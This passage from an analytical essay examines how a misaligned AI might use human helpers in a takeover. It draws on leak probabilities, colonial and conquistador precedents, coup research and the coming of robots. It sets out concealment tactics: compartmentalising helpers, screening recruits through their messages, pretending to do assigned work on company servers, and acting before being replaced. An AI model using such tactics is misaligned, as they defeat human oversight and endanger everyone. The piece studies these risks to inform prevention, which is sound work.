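If the larger share is 30 per cent, trade can protect people only while the AI would be less than 70 per cent as productive without them. Once it needs nobody (θ = 1), people must be able to threaten it with the loss of more than a share x_h of everything it could produce. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, so a peaceful agreement could still leave people poorer than before. On Mohseni's illustrative path, as the AI's bargaining power grows, people fall below their old standard before the AI reaches that degree of independence.

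The AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses which AI holds the contract when a model runs as thousands of copies, and whether reputation could replace rights. In their article, Salib and Goldstein argue that reputation works well among neighbours who deal with each other repeatedly, but much less well in a large economy of strangers.

With these rights, the AI could own the plant shop's $60,000 itself, hire Marta openly as a manager and sue her if she emptied the till. It would have less need for secret helpers, and it would have something to lose if a court found that it had broken the law. The rights would do least to restrain an AI with a plan that no court would tolerate, since it could not ask a judge to enforce its most important bargains.

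### The chance that nobody talks

An AI with such a plan would have to rely on its helpers' silence, and people often say that large conspiracies leak. In the simplest version of this claim, each helper has the same probability p of reporting the scheme at some point during its whole course, independently of the others. The chance that none of n helpers reports it is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, that chance is about 37 per cent with 100 helpers and under 1 per cent with 500. A report becomes more likely than not at 69 helpers.

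| Number of helpers | Silence if p = 0.1% | Silence if p = 1% | Silence if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | almost nil |

Nobody knows the right value of p, and the results in the table depend heavily on it. The history of compradors doesn't help to estimate it, because they worked for foreigners openly and there was no secret to betray.

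The formula also treats every helper as someone who could give the scheme away, but taskers who see only a single errand cannot. Suppose that 490 of the 500 helpers are such taskers and only 10 know what they are serving. The chance that all 10 stay silent is 90 per cent, rather than under 1 per cent. Some of the taskers may still notice something odd, and if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, the overall chance of silence drops to about 55 per cent. But a complaint about a strange delivery is much weaker evidence than a confession, and the police might not follow it up.

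The assumption of independence fails for helpers who share a cause, because they read the same messages, reassure each other and lose faith for the same reasons. In a hypothetical group of 100, the shared belief holds nine times in ten, and each helper then reports with probability 0.1 per cent. One time in ten a scandal destroys the belief, and the probability rises to 9.1 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that nobody reports is now 81 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for independent helpers. While the belief lasts, adding more believers makes such a group only slightly more likely to be exposed. When it fails, though, several people are likely to come forward at about the same time, and investigators will find it much easier to believe them.

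A shared cause does not always keep helpers silent. If the AI recruited all its helpers from one close group, a single member with doubts could persuade the rest. Police who got one member to cooperate could also learn the others' names, which they could not learn from taskers who have never met.

Governments would therefore gain most by encouraging reports from the few helpers who know. With ten such helpers, raising p, the chance that each one reports, from 1 to 5 per cent cuts the chance that none does from 90 to 60 per cent. Immunity for the first to come forward, a reward larger than the AI's fee and a staffed reporting line would all raise p. The AI could respond by reading its helpers' messages for signs of doubt, but these would not show that a helper had left his phone at home and walked to a police station.

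## How many helpers an AI takeover would need, and for how long

An AI takeover would be harder to keep secret if it needed many helpers who knew what they were serving. Ten such people might all keep quiet, but five hundred almost certainly would not. Historians of empire have faced a similar puzzle in explaining how small numbers of Europeans governed very large populations in Africa and Asia.

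The British historian Ronald Robinson (1972) argued in *Non-European foundations of European imperialism* that Europeans relied on local collaborators to set up their empires and then to help run them. In his account, colonial rule ended where the rulers ran out of collaborators, because Europe could not send enough people of its own to replace them.

Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, call this partly a truism, but one that most earlier historians had ignored. They also think Robinson paid too much attention to deals between elites, since interpreters, guards, clerks and soldiers did much of the work. Some of the cooperation was forced, because colonial states usually turned to violence when persuasion failed.

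Collaborators also did not always think well of the people they served. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had worked for the Mughal government, offered his services to the British in the 1770s, but he described how the misrule and corruption of East India Company officials were draining Bengal of its wealth.

Foreigners who arrived without much force had to offer something in return for local cooperation. The Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a formally independent Indian state, at first saw British envoys as possible clients or auxiliaries. He cooperated on condition that the British supplied troops for his wars against Indian rivals. An AI system with no army might make a similar bargain with a government by offering weapons research or help with hacking.

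*The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010) offers a rival theory based on differences in power. Wherever one side is much stronger, somebody will try to exploit the gap and will find a reason for doing so. On this view, collaborators make conquest easier but aren't necessary for it. The treaty ports fit both theories, since the British navy opened them and compradors made them profitable.

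Writers on AI are similarly divided. Some think a misaligned AI would depend on human allies, and others think a large enough gap in ability would make allies unnecessary. Robinson's theory has an important limit here, because European empires wanted taxes, crops and labour from the people they ruled, so they needed subjects for as long as they lasted. An AI that only wanted land, electricity and computers would have no lasting use for subjects, and would need collaborators only until it had something to replace them with.

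### Foreigners and local staff in numbers

Counts of compradors are scarce and would mean little on their own, because each comprador hired his own clerks, porters and watchmen. Better figures come from single firms and official inspections. The most striking figures come from the Spanish conquest of Mexico, which AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes.

| Case | Foreigners | Local people | Reliability |
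|---|---|---|---|
| Swire's sugar trade in China, 1922 | At most 14 inspectors | 13 interpreters and more than 300 agents | Good, but omits the agents' own staff |
| Mitsui's office in Zhangjiakou | 1 supervisor | 3 employees | Good, but a single small office |
| Consulates in Salonica, 1806 | 11 consulates | 75 dragomans and servants on the books | Good after the inspection, poor before it |
| Cortés's final assault on the Aztec capital, 1521 | About 1,000 soldiers | 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors | Rough estimates |

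Swire's figures work out to more than 20 agents for each foreign inspector. In Salonica, only 18 of the 75 people on the official list still had their status after the inspection, so an official list could be very misleading.

The Mexican numbers are the least certain. The higher estimate of Cortés's allies is two and a half times the lower one. The post's author is also not a historian and drew on encyclopedia articles. On either estimate, though, about 99 per cent of the army was local.

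The ratios vary so much because the foreigners wanted different things. Swire wanted to sell sugar through people who already sold it, and Cortés wanted to capture a city of more than 200,000 people. An AI would need far fewer helpers to rent a building than to hold a country by force.

### Allies for an AI without a body

In a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argued that human allies could make up for an AI's lack of a body. The AI systems he considers are no more intelligent than people but have an advantage in numbers. He supposes that training such a system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year.

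People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to look for a "headquarters", a property where they could run safely and build up equipment. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or a promise of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would rent buildings and servers with money the AIs had shown them how to make. The authorities might not notice the headquarters because it would officially belong to humans.

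He doesn't say how many of these allies there are. In a second version of the story, where people have deliberately run very few AIs, a single system hacks into some servers, copies itself and recruits "a few human allies" to rent more. The helpers therefore join early and provide property more than physical force.

The plan has the same weakness as the plant shop in Marta's name, because whoever rents the headquarters can end the lease, sell the equipment or show the police around. A large server site also needs electricians and technicians, who would wonder what it was for.

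Karnofsky's other suggestion avoids this. The AIs could stay on the servers of the company that runs them and pretend to do their assigned work. The company's staff would then keep the machines running without anyone having to join a conspiracy. This seems the more likely course for a system that already works inside a large company, though the company could discover the deception at any time. A later response, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, objects that the essay leaves out the likely geopolitics. These could hinder or help the AIs, since rival governments might watch large computing sites closely, or one might shelter an AI that offered it an advantage.

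Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Impacts post in 2020, took the argument further. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. None of them had overwhelming technology. Cortés acted without permission and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

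In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades some people to obey, uses them to win a fight, and gains more followers from the victory. An AI takeover might therefore look like a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. By the end, the advisers would be the real rulers, using the people who obeyed them against those who did not.

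The most common objection is that disease made such conquests possible. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec and Inca populations, perhaps 60 to 90 per cent of the Incas within a few years. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and critics attribute this partly to Africans' immunity to the same diseases. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories. Afonso's success supports him, because neither plague nor civil war played a part in it. But Afonso only wanted ports, so his case is a weak precedent for ruling whole countries.

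Another objection is that many of Cortés's allies resented Aztec rule before he arrived, and they had their own armies and leaders. One commenter on the talk pointed out that the Spaniards left most local rulers in place for years and took over existing systems of tribute. An AI could find allies on this scale only by joining an existing conflict as one side's adviser or supplier. It would then have thousands of helpers who believed, correctly, that they were fighting for their own cause.

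The Spaniards broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region, although the people of Tlaxcala, their main allies, kept a favoured status. In *The Silicon Conquistadors*, Lobo instead applies the comparison to unscrupulous people, expecting them to use AI against everyone else for their own gain, much as some local people gained by working with colonisers.

### A smaller coalition

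Other writers think a capable enough AI would hardly need allies. Karnofsky recounts this older view, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence*. On this view, an AI far beyond human ability could improve its own design, break into computers everywhere, manipulate people, earn enormous sums and invent weapons that were cheap to build. The people it manipulated would be helpers only in a loose sense.

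Even this AI would need someone to mix the chemicals or assemble the parts for its first weapon, until it controlled machines that could do the work. When RentAHuman opened, Semafor recalled the old warning about AI systems paying people to act for them, and hoped that none of the site's advertisements asked anyone to "synthesize viral DNA". One laboratory technician who thinks the order is routine might be enough. On this view, the AI would need few helpers, and their jobs are the ones a government could most usefully control.

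Coup researchers call the smallest group that could seize power the minimum viable coalition. According to *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a 2026 forum post, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model reduced the number of people needed for targeted disruption. Anthropic had considered the model too dangerous to release publicly. A few people with a strong hacking system might shut down a power grid, but governing the country afterwards is harder because it takes police, officials and soldiers, or something that does their work.

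Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine that last possibility in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and because each of them can refuse to cooperate, some power is spread through society. If AI systems can do these jobs and obey one person, that person can seize power without persuading anybody. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force, because the new ruler could replace the strikers with AI.

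The paper is mainly concerned with heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. An AI system might hide a loyalty to one of these people and build the same loyalty into the systems it helps to design. In the paper's illustrative story, the head of a government AI project acts without any human accomplices. He does this across several generations of systems, and the military then deploys drones and robots that secretly answer to him. He uses them to surround the White House.

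This reverses the usual question about helpers, because the human is the principal and the AI systems are the workforce. The danger comes from a ruler who no longer depends on people. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, adds that alignment would not help in this case, because a perfectly obedient AI could serve a person who was staging a coup.

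A misaligned AI could also let such a leader do its work. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* raises the possibility that an AI could help someone take over a country and then keep that person in place because foreign governments prefer to deal with a human. The leader would believe he was in charge, but since he had replaced his human subordinates, he would have nobody to check the AI for him. He would be the only helper the AI needed, and probably the easiest to recruit, because he would come to it with his own plan.

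A military officer who doubts an alarm can decline to pass it on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and raises the question of whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could leave room for this kind of disobedience. Replacing the officer with a system that reliably follows orders removes this safeguard along with the delay of waiting for a human decision.

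### No conspiracy at all

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without any AI system needing to plan it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas wanted wages, and because the customer earns a wage too.

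If AI systems do the work more cheaply, people earn less in wages, and their spending has less influence on what gets produced. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that did not. Firms would then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change would make the others harder to reverse.

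In this scenario, millions of people help, but only by making ordinary decisions, such as a manager choosing the cheaper supplier. None of them has a secret to report, so measures that would expose a conspiracy, such as rewards for informers, would not work.

The argument depends on AI systems becoming better than people at nearly everything, including manual work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for all assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because if the loss of wages set off a deep economic crisis, it could also cut investment in the chips and power stations that further progress depends on. The crisis might then give people a chance to change course, or it might weaken the governments that would have to act.

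### Thousands of workers under one manager

Whichever of these routes an AI system took, it could direct many more people than a foreign firm could. A human manager can supervise perhaps ten people closely, so 10,000 workers would need four levels of managers, with 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 at each level, or 1,111 in all. If an AI system spent half an hour a day on each worker, 209 copies running around the clock could supervise all 10,000.

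The secrecy gained by using AI managers may matter more than the saving in wages. In a human organisation, managers can see how the jobs fit together, so any of the 111 people in the upper three layers might work out the plan and talk about it. If copies of one system hold all these posts, 10,000 people can work on a project that no human understands as a whole.

Paying 10,000 workers $25 a day would cost $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year, and banks watch payments of this size. A single discovery could also expose the whole operation, because police who learned how the system wrote its messages or moved its money could look for the same pattern elsewhere. This would be harder with 1,111 human managers, who would each have their own habits.

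Job losses could make helpers easier to find, but they would affect helpers' loyalty more than their number. CFG's *AI labour shocks* treats large-scale disruption of work by AI as a plausible near-term scenario for Europe, including in creative and decision-making jobs long thought safe. RentAHuman already had far more applicants than jobs in its first weeks, so a shortage of taskers was not holding AI agents back.

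In the earlier example of a $10,000 theft, a closely watched helper earning $500 a month more than he could elsewhere had to expect 25 months of work before honesty paid better than stealing. If he has no other prospects and the AI pays $2,500 a month more than his unemployment benefit, five months is enough. An AI system could therefore trust people more in a bad labour market without watching them more closely.

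Job losses would not supply every kind of helper. A laid-off accountant might agree to hold a bank account, but losing a job does not earn anyone the trust of bankers, suppliers or colleagues in parliament. Job losses would also be uneven. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects the early years of a robot boom to draw more people into factories, because investors would be competing for builders and machinists. Office workers might be cheap to hire while electricians became expensive.

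### Until the robots arrive

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call rapid, self-reinforcing growth in physical production an industrial explosion. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes three phases. In the first, people work under the direction of AI. In the second, robots and factories that can build more of themselves take over. In the third, manufacturing places individual atoms.

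Human helpers would matter in the first phase of a takeover. An AI could talk a beginner through a repair by watching through a camera and naming the next bolt to loosen. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, mentions unskilled workers coached by AI as a possible step toward a robot economy.

How much this phase could achieve is uncertain. A reader commenting on Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* passes on an objection from the researcher David Manheim. He objects that the essay assumes workers' abilities cluster around an average, when the best may be many times better than the rest. Coaching every welder to the level of the best would double output if the best does twice as much as a typical one, and multiply it by ten if the best does ten times as much. If the objection is right and coaching can pass on whatever makes the best workers good, an AI would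 need fewer people than the essay suggests.

This process is still at an early stage in late 2026. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reports that AI systems can now run robot arms, fly drones, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. If a $30,000 robot worked day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

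Those robots cannot yet do most of what people do with their hands. Binder also notes that there are few autonomous robots and that the machine tools for making more are in short supply. The laundry and box tasks show that general-purpose control is improving, but neither involves an unfamiliar building, a locked gate or a suspicious receptionist. To get a hard drive from someone's office in December 2026, an AI system would still have to send a person.

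Binder then asks what would happen once AI could do all human intellectual work. Using American data on what each industry buys from the others, he finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. But overall production would take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation about four. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

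Kokotajlo expects a robot economy within months of superintelligent systems starting work on it, partly because they could convert car factories, which already make similar components. Binder's estimate is slower because he assumes no new technology. A buildup of months would leave people little time to notice what they were building, while one of several years would include elections, strikes and new laws. Binder's figures are the better guide to a cautious case because they rest on measured quantities of steel, machinery and power. They do not rule out the faster case, since he expects new technology to arrive long before resources run short.

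The number of people working under AI direction might therefore rise before it fell. During the boom, millions could be openly building robots for ordinary companies at good wages. If a misaligned AI controlled the robots' software, these workers would unknowingly have helped it more than any secret recruit. Karnofsky describes a similar scenario in which people help manufacture robots that contain a hidden way for AIs to take control.

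Some jobs may be hard to automate. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to that one. By the same arithmetic, an AI that wanted only today's level of output would still depend heavily on people, since it would need about a twentieth of the workforce.

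Robots would also replace some helpers sooner than others. Couriers and guards would lose their value first, because a machine can do their work but cannot own a building or vouch for a supplier. An AI that still had to deal with banks and courts would go on needing people like Marta. In practice, it could drop her only when it had enough force to ignore a court's decisions.

A helper who sees this coming has reason to distrust the AI's long-term promises. Mohseni applies a standard idea from the study of war, that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. The AI's promises would bind best if people obtained them while they could still halt the development of more independent AI. An individual helper who expects a robot to take the job in a year has only $6,000 of extra pay to lose at $500 a month, too little to deter the $10,000 theft.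 An AI's remaining helpers might therefore become less reliable as it gets close to doing without people.

### When a refusal would matter

An AI could easily recruit someone without depending on them. If a hundred couriers are willing to carry a package for $25, the AI pays about $25 even if the delivery is worth $10,000 to it, and one courier's refusal delays the AI by a few minutes. Mohseni proves more generally that when several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each receives no more than it would get if bargaining failed, however badly the AI needs the supply.

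The result changes if the suppliers act together or if there is only one. Mohseni calls such a position a chokepoint. Engineers at the few plants that make advanced chips or the operators of a large data centre might hold one. In a computed example, a small group that controls what the AI needs stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else becomes worse off much earlier. People at a chokepoint could stop an AI, but they would also have the most to gain from serving it.

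*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a different source of human power. In its model, a misaligned and much stronger AI chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. People can threaten to produce only enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, so a patient AI is better off paying them in advance. The threat works only if people can coordinate and the AI wants what they make, so it would fail against an AI with its own factories.

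Helpers who know what they are joining raise a further difficulty, because the AI has to ask them first. Suppose it approaches candidates for a job one at a time. Each accepts with probability a, reports the approach with probability r, and otherwise ignores it. The chance that the AI fills the job before anyone reports it is a/(a + r). For k such jobs, the chance of filling them all without a report is

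(a/(a + r))ᵏ

Here are the results if one candidate in ten accepts. The probabilities are invented.

| Jobs that need a knowing helper | One candidate in 100 reports | One candidate in 20 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 30% |
| 10 | 39% | 2% |
| 30 | 6% | almost nil |

On these numbers, a plan that needs three people who know what they are helping with is realistic, but one that needs thirty is not. The AI could improve its odds by studying people's messages and approaching only those with an even chance of accepting. If one in 100 of them still reported it, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of filling thirty jobs before anyone did so. It could also start with a harmless request and reveal more gradually, so that anyone who dropped out early had little to report. The formula assumes that somebody takes each report seriously, but a police officer might dismiss one about a strange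 chatbot.

Helpers could therefore decide the outcome only if the AI needed something it could not get by hacking a machine or from people who thought they were doing ordinary work. The people who could supply it would also have to understand what they were being asked for, and either be few or be able to refuse together. Finally, the AI would have to be unable to wait for robots that could replace them.

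An AI that expected capable robots in five years, and expected to survive until then, could behave perfectly and recruit nobody. But developers now replace their leading models within months, and an AI whose successor might not share its goals has reason to act sooner. Human helpers would matter most to an AI that could plan a takeover but had little time and no machines of its own.

People trying to prevent a takeover therefore have reason to measure how much AI systems still depend on humans. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires humans, along with the systems' capabilities. A government could ask how long a data centre would keep running if its staff walked out, or how many people a chip plant could lose before it stopped. If the data centre would stop within a few days, its staff could still shut it down by walking out.
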